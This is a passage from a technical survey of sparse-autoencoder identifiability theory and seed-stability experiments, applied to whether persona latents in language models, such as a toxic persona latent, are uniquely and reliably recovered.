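Even a dictionary that reached this floor would satisfy the coherence condition only for $k < 14.7$, or up to 14 active latents. To cover $k = 64$, the coherence would have to be below $1/127$, or about 0.008, which no dictionary of this shape can achieve. With 16,384 latents, the activations would need more than 8,128 entries before that became possible.

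But the spark can be as high as 769, which would make exact codes unique up to $k = 384$. The sparsity level of 64 lies between the two limits.

The same is true of Arditi and Chen's SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, which researchers have used to study personas. It has 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions, with 64 active. For a dictionary of that size, the coherence condition could cover at most 33 active latents, while the highest possible spark would cover 2,048.

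The gap exists because the coherence bound allows for the worst case, in which all the overlaps between columns add up. Two codes with 64 active latents each can involve 128 columns. If each of the other 127 overlapped a given column by 0.035 with the same sign, the total would be $127 \times 0.035 \approx 4.5$, more than enough to reproduce a column of length 1. In a random dictionary, the overlaps have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.4. A random dictionary of this size would have a coherence of roughly 0.2, because among 134 million pairs a few are bound to be unusually close. The coherence bound would then guarantee unique codes only up to $k = 2$, while the dictionary's spark of 769 guarantees them up to $k = 384$.

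Failing the coherence test is therefore not evidence that a dictionary's codes are ambiguous. The question stays open because the decisive test would require checking more than $10^{323}$ sets of 128 latents, which is infeasible. Even a spark of 769 would settle little in practice. Suppose "villain" is $(1,0,0)$, "sarcastic" is $(0,1,0)$, and the "sarcastic villain" direction is tilted slightly out of their plane, so that it is proportional to $(1,1,0.02)$. The three are no longer linearly dependent, but replacing the combined latent with the two separate ones changes the reconstruction by only 1.4% of its length. An SAE whose errors are larger than that can't distinguish the two codes.

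When there is error, the relevant condition is restricted isometry, which is less restrictive than the coherence condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, quote the standard requirement for recovering sparse codes, $d \ge C k \log(n/k)$, where $C$ is a constant independent of $d$, $k$ and $n$. Many kinds of random dictionary allow sparse codes to be recovered in this range. For the example, $k \log(n/k)$ is about 355, so a width of 768 is enough if $C$ is no more than about 2.2. But a trained dictionary is not random, and a few near-duplicate features are enough to violate restricted isometry.

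### When the dictionary is also unknown

An SAE has to find the directions and the codes together. Uniqueness again means uniqueness apart from order and scale.

In the simplest case, each activation has one active latent and so lies along one of $n$ lines. Any other dictionary of $n$ directions that fits the data with one active latent per activation must have a direction on each line, provided the data include at least one activation from each. With more active latents, there may be no activations along any single latent's direction, so the argument uses subspaces. If $k = 2$, the activations that combine "character" with "sarcastic" fill one plane, and those that combine "character" with "angry" fill another. The two planes meet along the "character" direction. The classical theorems extend this idea to larger $k$ and differ mainly in how many combinations the data must contain.

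In *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved uniqueness without noise for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. In Hillar and Sommer's restatement, the proof assumes that every activation has exactly $k$ active latents and that every possible set of $k$ latents occurs in at least $k + 1$ activations. It also assumes that the latents' strengths vary enough that $k + 1$ activations lie in a common $k$-dimensional subspace only when they share the same active latents. An observer could then recognise each set of latents from its subspace. The theorem shows uniqueness only among dictionaries with spark above $2k$, meaning that any $2k$ directions are linearly independent.

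Hillar and Sommer removed the last restriction by requiring spark above $2k$ only of the original dictionary. No rival dictionary with the same number of latents and $k$-sparse codes can then fit the activations, however badly conditioned it is. With random strengths, $k + 1$ activations per combination are again enough, with probability 1. Their construction of one fixed set of codes that is guaranteed to work for every suitable dictionary uses more, $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ activations in total.

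These sample sizes are far beyond any experiment. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, there are about $3.7 \times 10^{180}$ combinations of latents, and the theorem requires 65 activations from each. The SAE that contains GPT-4o's toxic persona latent was trained on about $10^{11}$ tokens. The theorems prove only that samples this large are sufficient, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with fewer.

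Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, showed that far fewer activations can be enough in a favourable case. They assumed no noise, an invertible dictionary with exactly as many directions as dimensions, and latents that switch on at random and independently of one another. About $n \log n$ activations then determine the dictionary with high probability, which is some constant times 5,100 for $n = 768$. Fewer could not be enough when each latent is active only about once in $n$ activations, because every direction has to appear at least once. The proof uses each latent's strengths across the whole sample. Mixing two latents produces a list of strengths with more nonzero entries than either had alone, so the sparsest lists are the original ones. The result does not cover the example dictionary, which has 21 times as many latents as dimensions and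 in which "villain" and "character" do not occur independently.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the uniqueness result to noisy data. If a rival dictionary reconstructs the data with a small enough error, its directions and codes must match the originals to within an amount proportional to that error. The paper also reduces the number of combinations needed. If the latents are arranged in a circle, the runs of $k$ neighbours are enough, which means 16,384 combinations for the example dictionary instead of $10^{180}$. The spark condition can be relaxed too, because a dependent set of latents does no harm if the combinations in the data never use its members together.

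However, the theorem still requires more than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ activations from each combination, so the total remains astronomical. In simulations on small cases, a small fraction of the required number was nearly always enough. The constant that multiplies the error is also generally impractical to compute, and for a realistic dictionary it might be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

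| Theorem | Condition on the dictionary | Noise | Combinations in the data | Activations that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Spark above $2k$, for the rival as well | None | Every set of $k$ latents | $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer | Spark above $2k$, for the original only | None | Every set of $k$ latents | $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ with random strengths |
| Spielman and colleagues | Square and invertible | None | Random and independent | About $n \log n$ |
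| Garfinkle and Hillar | Spark condition only for the combinations seen | Bounded | A varied family, possibly only $n$ sets | More than $(k-1)\binom{n}{k}$ per set |

Most of these results take the number of latents as known, whereas SAE researchers have to guess it. Garfinkle and Hillar allow the learned dictionary to be too large, but each surplus latent can remove $r - 1$ true directions from the guarantee, where $r$ is the number of combinations in which each true direction appears. In the circular arrangement $r$ is 64. An SAE with 100 latents too many would still be guaranteed to contain 10,084 of the 16,384 true directions, but with 261 too many the theorem guarantees none. That is an error of 1.6%, whereas researchers often choose the number of latents by doubling. Some newer theorems deal with SAEs specifically. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers an unknown number of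 features, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves a unique optimum under extreme sparsity.

### Directions that always occur together

No amount of data makes the decomposition unique if the features always occur in the same combination. Let "villain" be the direction $(1,0)$ and "sarcastic" the direction $(0,1)$, and suppose every training text that contains one also contains the other, with strengths in the ratio 3 to 4. Every such activation is then a multiple of $(3,4)$. A dictionary with the two original directions fits perfectly, using two latents with strengths $3t$ and $4t$. So does a dictionary with the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and strength $5t$. Many other pairs also fit, since any two directions with $(3,4)$ between them can be weighted to add up to it. The data determine only the weighted sum of the two original directions, not how to divide it.

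As in the absorption example, sparsity favours the combined direction. Its L1 penalty is proportional to $5t$, compared with $7t$ for the separate pair, and in a TopK SAE it uses one latent instead of two, which frees a place for another.

Letting the ratio vary is not enough to recover the two original directions. Suppose it ranges from 1 : 2 to 2 : 1, with the traits still always together. The activations then fill a wedge between the directions $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The data determine the plane, but any two directions in it that enclose the wedge can serve as the dictionary. For the activation $(1,1)$, the summed strength is 2 with the original pair and 1.49 with the two edges of the wedge, so an L1 penalty would favour the edges. Each latent would then mix villainy and sarcasm, with a different trait dominant in each.

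Garfinkle and Hillar call the missing condition the singleton intersection property. It requires each latent to be the only one common to all the combinations in which it occurs. "Villain" fails because every combination that contains "villain" also contains "sarcastic". In their analysis of SAEs, Nelson and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call sufficient richness, that no two latents always occur together.

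The property also fails when only one of two features depends on the other. If villains are always characters, every combination that includes "villain" also includes "character", even though "character" often occurs without "villain". This is why two dictionaries fitted the same activations in the absorption example. Personas seem especially likely to have this structure, since a toxic speaker is also a speaker, and often a character in a story or a user in an argument. No study cited here has measured how often persona latents violate the property. If they often do, the classical theorems would not guarantee that they are unique, even with no error and unlimited data of the same kind. Text that separated the traits could help.

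### The best solution and the solution that training finds

All these theorems describe the solutions that fit the data. Hillar and Sommer state that if a method succeeds in reconstructing the data sparsely, it recovers the original dictionary, but they leave open whether a method will succeed.

Success would be easier to ensure if the loss were convex, because any local optimum would then be the best solution overall. With a convex loss, the midpoint between two solutions never has a higher loss than the average of the two. SAE losses are not convex. Swapping two latents in an optimal SAE, encoder and decoder together, gives an equally good SAE. But the midpoint between the two versions has two identical latents, each pointing between the original directions, and it generally fits worse.

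*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how training can get stuck. The data contain two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur together, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. With one latent for each feature, the SAE would reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose instead that the first latent responds to both features with strength 1 and has the decoder vector $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the second never fires. Each feature is then reconstructed as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of $\tfrac12$, so the total loss is 1.

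Small changes to the encoder, the decoder, or both do not reduce this loss. As long as the second latent stays weaker than the first on both inputs, a single direction has to represent two perpendicular vectors, and the total squared error can't fall below 1. If the features were "villain" and "sarcastic", a researcher would find one latent that fires on both, even though only a separate latent for each is optimal.

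Tang and colleagues show that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero reconstruction loss without recovering any of the true features. This is a failure of uniqueness that better training would not fix.

Some theoretical results concern training, but their guarantees are limited. In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the criterion behind K-SVD, an older dictionary-learning algorithm. A run that starts close enough to such a minimum can converge to it, but a run from a random start may end up elsewhere. Spielman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that provably finds the true dictionary in their square, noiseless setting if at most about $\sqrt{n}$ latents are active at a time. It solves a series of linear programs, which is quite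 unlike SAE training.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that L1 dictionary learning can be rewritten as a convex problem if the dictionary is wide enough. For $N$ activations, the proof needs $N(N+1)/2$ latents, so 1,000 activations would require 500,500. At that width, the dictionary assigns a separate latent to every ray along which data occur, which is no longer a useful description. Dorrell also derives conditions that any local optimum must meet, which imply that no latent fires only when another is active. The absorption example therefore extends to every local optimum, where no "villain" latent can fire only alongside a "character" latent.

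Ordinary SAE training can fall far short of recovering a known dictionary. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 vectors with 80 entries, each combining five of 100 random directions. The spark of such a dictionary is almost certainly 81, and it only has to exceed 10 for the codes to be unique. They trained standard TopK SAEs with ten seeds and paired each learned direction with a true one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which was only 0.48. Between seeds, it was 0.57. An SAE variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81 against the true directions, with less than a third of the standard SAEs' reconstruction loss.

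The sample was much smaller than the 450 million activations the classical theorem would require, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true dictionary was the only solution. But the ordered variant's lower loss shows that the standard SAEs had not reached the best solution. This advantage may not be general, because in a second synthetic test, Wang, Quach and colleagues found that the ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the standard ones and had a higher loss.

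Comparing losses can therefore help to interpret a disagreement between two runs. Suppose a persona latent appears in one SAE but not in another trained with the same settings. If their losses on the same held-out data differ clearly, at least the worse run has not reached the optimum, so the latent's absence from that run is weak evidence against it. If the losses are nearly equal, the data may allow several decompositions, or both runs may be stuck at different suboptimal solutions. Only a third solution with a lower loss would show that neither run had reached the optimum.

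## Whether trained sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

Nobody can check the spark or the restricted isometry property of a realistic dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues replaced these conditions with weaker ones that researchers can estimate from a trained SAE. They proved that SAEs meeting the weaker conditions must nearly agree, then retrained SAEs on synthetic data and real activations to measure how closely they agreed. They did not test persona latents, so applying their results to personas is an inference.

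### Agreement between runs

Take two SAEs trained independently on the same data, with encoders $f$ and $f'$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if there is a single way of reordering the latents and flipping their signs, written as a matrix $\Pi$, such that

$$\lVert f(x) - \Pi f'(x) \rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D - D'\Pi^{\mathsf T} \rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

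for almost every activation $x$. The definition assumes unlimited data and is informative only if the two tolerances are small. It doesn't refer to a true dictionary, so researchers can test it by retraining. Two runs that agree may share a mistake, but if they disagree, at least one of them has not found the true features.

The definition covers the codes as well as the dictionary because the codes can be undetermined even when the dictionary is stable, as in the earlier example of four directions in a plane. Nelson and colleagues' general proof uses a similar dictionary, with two perpendicular directions and two blends of them.

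This dictionary is deliberately bad, since all its directions lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. The proof also allows negative strengths. With the nonnegative strengths of a standard SAE, the blends can reproduce only activations that lie between them. The theorem therefore shows that dictionary agreement is not enough, but it does not show that trained dictionaries have this defect.

### A measurable form of restricted isometry

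The full restricted isometry property covers every small set of latents, including sets that never occur. Nelson and colleagues use an approximate restricted isometry property, which covers only sets obtained by pooling the active latents of two observed tokens. Any guarantee based on the approximate property applies only to activations like those in the data.

They estimate it by taking the $2k$ latents with the largest values on a token, before the cut-off to $k$, because these are the most likely to interfere with one another. For a set $S$ of directions of length 1, their score works out as

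$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

This score adds up each latent's squared cosine similarities with the others in the set, then averages the totals. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about $79/768 \approx 0.10$, and SAEs trained on synthetic data with a random true dictionary scored between 0.098 and 0.106. A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so its co-active latents overlap nearly twice as much as random directions. With a training penalty on overlap, the score fell to 0.114.

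A low score doesn't show that the property holds, because the score is an average and the theorem depends on the worst case. If one of the 80 random directions were an exact copy of another, some codes would be completely ambiguous, but the score would rise only to about 0.13, which is still below the Pythia SAE's score.

### The near-identifiability theorem

The main theorem shows that if two SAEs both have this property, reconstruct every activation accurately enough, and have latents that occur in varied combinations and strengths, then their dictionaries and codes must nearly match. The mismatch approaches zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

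The proof first matches sets of latents, then single latents. Reconstructions that use the same $k$ latents lie in a flat patch of $k$ dimensions. Both SAEs reconstruct the same activations accurately, so each patch of the first must lie close to a patch of the second. If two patches in the first SAE share only the latent "villain", the matching patches in the second must also share exactly one latent, and its direction must be close to that of "villain". Repeating this for every latent pairs the latents of the two dictionaries.

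After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the main argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and replaced it. The strengths for each set of active latents must now spread over a region of positive volume, so no latent's strength can be a fixed multiple of another's. They checked a version without probabilities in Lean, and connected it to the distribution of activations with a written proof.

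The theorem permits very little error. For activations of length 1, with the offsets set to zero, the error on every activation must satisfy

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta\,(1-\delta)\,\alpha}{8\sqrt{k}\,(\alpha+2)}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{1-\Big(\tfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the restricted isometry level, and $\zeta$ measures how independently the strengths vary. In the most favourable case, $\delta = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$, so with $k = 40$ the limit is $1/(24\sqrt{40})$, or about 0.7% of the activation's length. The TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 41% of the length. This is about 60 times the limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, whatever their dictionaries are like.

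### Tests on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic and real activations, changing only the seed between runs in each case. The synthetic activations had 768 entries and were exact combinations of 4,096 random directions. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, and the SAEs for these had 4,096 latents and $k = 40$ and were trained on 512 million tokens.

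They made three changes to the TopK design, one after another. The first keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitudes, along with their signs, so a latent can subtract its direction as well as add it. The second adds the penalty on overlap. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity after pairing the latents of two runs. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

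| Design | Synthetic: error | Similarity | Code overlap | Pythia: error | Similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder (full method) | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

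On synthetic data, the full method made the runs almost identical. Its typical error was about 3% of the length, several times the theorem's limit, so SAEs can agree under much looser conditions than the theorem requires. The comparison puts plain TopK at a disadvantage, because the synthetic strengths could be positive or negative. An SAE with only positive strengths would need 8,192 latents to represent the data exactly, and plain TopK had 4,096. Most of the gain in similarity came from allowing negative strengths.

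On Pythia-160M, the full method had the lowest error but slightly less agreement than plain TopK. Signed TopK alone gave the most consistent dictionaries and codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the full method again had the lowest error and the least similar dictionaries. A code overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. A persona monitor built on one run could therefore behave differently from one built on another.

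To locate the problem, Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoders with a greedy solver that computes each activation's code from the dictionary. For signed TopK on synthetic data, this raised code overlap from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good and the encoder was the bottleneck. On Pythia, the solver's codes agreed less than the encoder's for all four designs. The overlap penalty still raised the solver's code overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the dictionaries became slightly less similar, which suggests that reducing the overlap it penalizes helps to determine the codes.

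Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to optimisation, because the five-step encoder could represent better solutions but did not reach the same one each time. They add that the SAEs may be too small for the data. Real activations may also permit several decompositions at this level of error. The experiment can't distinguish between these three explanations. The synthetic data had exactly 40 active features per activation, chosen independently, and a dictionary of known size, but real activations may have none of these properties.

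### The encoder's limits

An encoder computes a code in one pass, while classical methods solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation. The accuracy lost by this shortcut is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on image models, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

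*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard encoder cannot recover every sparse code when there are more latents ($n$) than dimensions ($d$). Let $M = W_{\mathrm{enc}}D$, which gives the encoder's response to each dictionary direction. When latent $i$ is active alone with strength 1, the encoder must return 1 for $i$ and zero or less for every other latent. When $i$ and $j$ are both active with strength 1, the response for $i$ is $1 + M_{ij}$, which must still be 1, so $M_{ij} = 0$ for every pair. $M$ must therefore be the $n \times n$ identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But $M$ maps through a $d$-dimensional space, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $n$.

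This is a worst-case result. O'Neill and colleagues note earlier work showing that a one-step encoder can recover most codes from suitable random distributions if its weights start near the true dictionary. In their own synthetic tests, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, solving for each code separately matched the true codes over 10% better than an SAE did. On GPT-2 Small, an encoder with one hidden layer had lower error than a standard SAE and used fewer latents per token. Its latents were also easier to explain, with a median score of 0.83 in an automated test, against about 0.6 for the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK SAEs.

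The rank argument also limits a theorem by Song and colleagues, who argue that TopK SAEs trained on enough data must learn the same dictionary if they achieve exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. Their proof assumes a round-trip property, under which decoding any code with at most $k$ active latents and encoding the result returns the same code. Two different codes of this kind therefore cannot decode to the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both. This means the dictionary's spark is above $2k$, so Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem applies.

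Wang, Quach and colleagues, who cite this result, wrongly describe the round-trip property as a consequence of exact sparsity and zero error. With the four directions in the plane and $k = 2$, an encoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly by choosing one exact code for each, even though other exact codes exist and the spark is only 3. An ordinary TopK SAE with more latents than dimensions and $k$ of at least 2 also can't have the round-trip property. TopK passes on the selected values unchanged, so returning every code correctly would again require $M$ to be the identity.

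The theorem's conclusion can still be nearly right, because an encoder only has to handle the codes that occur. In Song and colleagues' synthetic test, also with 16 directions in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty.

For personas, the encoder's limits affect monitoring more than steering, because steering uses only the decoder direction. Monitoring uses the latent's activation, which depends on the encoder, so a latent with a well-determined direction could still fail to activate on some toxic speech.

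### Optimal dictionaries when the data are not sparse

The classical theorems and the synthetic tests assume that activations are sparse sums of features. Dorrell's conditions for local optima of L1 dictionary learning hold without this assumption. Dorrell's analysis leaves out the encoder, so it describes an SAE with no amortisation gap.

The condition for two latents has a simple form. Let $\theta$ be the angle between latents $a$ and $b$, $z_b$ the strength of $b$, and $m_b$ its average strength over all tokens. At a local optimum,

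$$\min_{a\ \text{off}} z_b \;\le\; (1-\cos\theta)\,m_b \;\le\; \max_{a\ \text{off}} z_b ,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the tokens on which $a$ is inactive. If $a$ is "character" and $b$ is "villain", then $b$ is zero whenever $a$ is off. Both ends of the inequality are zero, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two latents must have the same direction. Splitting and absorption both get around this by making the latents mutually exclusive.

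The conditions can also fail when a feature has no latent of its own. If the dictionary has a "character" latent but none for "villain", then at the optimum the "character" direction tilts towards the villain direction, even if the two were perpendicular in the model, rather than leaving villain entirely in the reconstruction error. Steering with that latent would then add some villainy too, although no one has tested this with persona latents.

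Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on the web text used for training or on English Wikipedia. Violations did occur on French and German Wikipedia, computer code, and activations from other layers. One latent that encoded islands and beaches in the training text responded to indentation in code.

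So this SAE behaves like an optimal dictionary on its own data, but the result doesn't show that it is the only one. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the tests covered only pairs and samples of up to 100 latents. The tests may still be useful for persona research, because Wang and colleagues applied an SAE trained on a base model's activations to fine-tuned chat models. Testing the same inequality on the fine-tuned models' activations would be an easy way to check whether the dictionary still fits.

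### Whether a persona could meet the conditions

Because of the error limit, no latent in the SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a guarantee, including any persona latent. A persona latent could be further from a guarantee than most, since the limit applies to every activation and an SAE may reconstruct rare kinds of speech less accurately than average.

Overlap between latents is a more specific difficulty. Any two latents that each fire on some token can end up in the same pooled set, so $\delta$ must be at least as large as the highest cosine similarity between any two latents. Wang and colleagues' three sarcasm latents are unusually similar to one another. If two of them had a hypothetical similarity of 0.9, the permitted error would be about 24 times smaller than with perpendicular latents, for the same $\zeta$. Latents that are pieces of one split persona are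 the most likely to cause this problem.

The requirement for varied combinations is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a persona. Nelson and colleagues' proof needs a stricter version of the singleton intersection property, in which each latent must appear in two observed sets of active latents that have only that latent in common. A persona is a group of traits that tend to occur together. If hostility, boasting and contempt for the law always appeared together, none of them could meet this requirement. This is an inference that these papers did not test.

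A single latent for the whole bundle might be more likely to meet the requirement, since it could appear in varied settings. Latent #10 fires on wartime quotations, offensive chat messages and jailbreaks, which seem varied. But if another latent, such as one for reported speech, were active every time #10 was, #10 would fail the requirement no matter how much data there was.

One reply to the co-occurrence argument is that traits also occur apart, since text written by millions of people includes polite villains and sarcastic friends. The persona searches partly support this, because Arditi and Chen's list for Qwen has separate latents for fictional villains and for sarcasm. In principle, a few exceptions can be enough. For perpendicular directions, Dorrell's inequality requires only one token with neither trait and one where sarcasm reaches its average strength without villainy. That average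 is low because it includes all the tokens where sarcasm is absent.

In practice, an SAE with a large reconstruction error can merge two traits that nearly always occur together. Suppose sarcasm and villainy are perpendicular and equally strong, and that of every 100 tokens containing sarcasm, 99 also contain villainy. A single combined latent fits those 99 tokens exactly and misses half the squared length of the other one. Its overall error is about 0.25% of the total squared length, whereas the SAEs for Pythia-160M left 15% to 18% unexplained. The combined latent also frees one of the $k$ places on the 99 tokens, so training would probably keep it. Whether an SAE separates two traits therefore depends on how often they occur apart in its training text, not only on whether they ever do.

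Researchers could test part of this without retraining anything. For a given persona latent, they would list the tokens on which it fires and check whether any other latent is active on all of them. A single such latent would violate the requirement, and one active on nearly all of the tokens could mean the two are hard to separate.

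## Retraining with a different random seed

No theorem guarantees that a second training run would find the same latents, so researchers have tested this by retraining the SAE from another seed and looking for each latent in the new dictionary. The three main studies of this kind on language models covered latents in general and did not single out persona latents, so applying their figures to a toxic persona latent is an inference.

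### Comparing two dictionaries

The numbering of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent #10 in one run need not correspond to latent #10 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents by direction, usually using the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, even if that latent is already paired. One-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with a different latent in the second, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

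The two methods can disagree. Suppose the first SAE has the latents "villain" and "sarcastic villain", the second has "villain" and "pirate", and the similarities are as follows.

| | Second SAE: villain | Second SAE: pirate |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE: villain | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| First SAE: sarcastic villain | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents of the first SAE with the second SAE's "villain". One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which is 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25 rather than 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90. This pairs "sarcastic villain" with "pirate", at a similarity of only 0.30. Both latents would therefore count as recurring under nearest-neighbour matching, but only one would under one-to-one matching.

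The choice of matching method has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of recurring latents with either method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

Both teams count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. Chance would rarely produce such a value. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But 0.7 is a loose standard, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between the two directions. At that angle, about half of each direction's squared length is perpendicular to the other. The threshold is workable because Paulo and Belrose's similarities fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

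Two latents with the same decoder direction can still activate on different tokens if their encoder rows differ. Paulo and Belrose therefore match latents between the dictionaries twice, once by encoder and once by decoder. They call a latent shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

An experiment on image models shows why the encoder matters. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. As a check, Li shuffled each SAE's encoder rows but kept its decoder directions, which gave every latent a match with a decoder similarity of exactly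 1, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

Li also derived the corresponding error at the layer where the SAE operates:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the two latents' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a pair with $c = 0.7$, the error is at least $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, about twice the limit of 0.25, even if the latents fire in perfect proportion. The error at the layer can stay within the limit only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A persona latent that only just meets the usual threshold in a second SAE is therefore not a close substitute for the original in an ablation.

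### How often latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the SAEs differed only in their starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would have been missing from all eight, so the latents must differ greatly in how reliably they recur. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

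Gerasimov and colleagues measured this variation latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They used a billion tokens in the same order for every run. Taking one SAE as the reference, they counted the other SAEs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent. If $X_i$ is that count for latent $i$, its estimated reappearance rate is

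$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. A latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them (91 or more of 95) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (four or fewer). 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell between the two thresholds.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

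They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Few latents were stable in these SAEs, across a wide range of similarity thresholds. So the stability of latents from the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned, not on the SAE method alone. This control does not rule out a shared bias in how SAEs divide up what the model has learned, such as the preference for absorbed directions.

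Song and colleagues summarise agreement between two dictionaries in a single number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. They match the decoder directions one to one and average the absolute similarities:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}\big|,$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of latent $i$ and all directions have length 1. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had a similar average, 0.81, with a smaller dictionary.

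Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of the model's features. Song and colleagues reply that the right design and training can make SAE features highly consistent across seeds, and that researchers should routinely report consistency alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They add that even a consistent dictionary can give plausible but wrong explanations of the model.

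### What the unstable latents contribute

If unstable latents did little, their instability would matter less. To test how much latents do, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of them and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To compensate, the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still changed both measures only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The stable latents evidently carry most of what the SAE captures about ordinary text.

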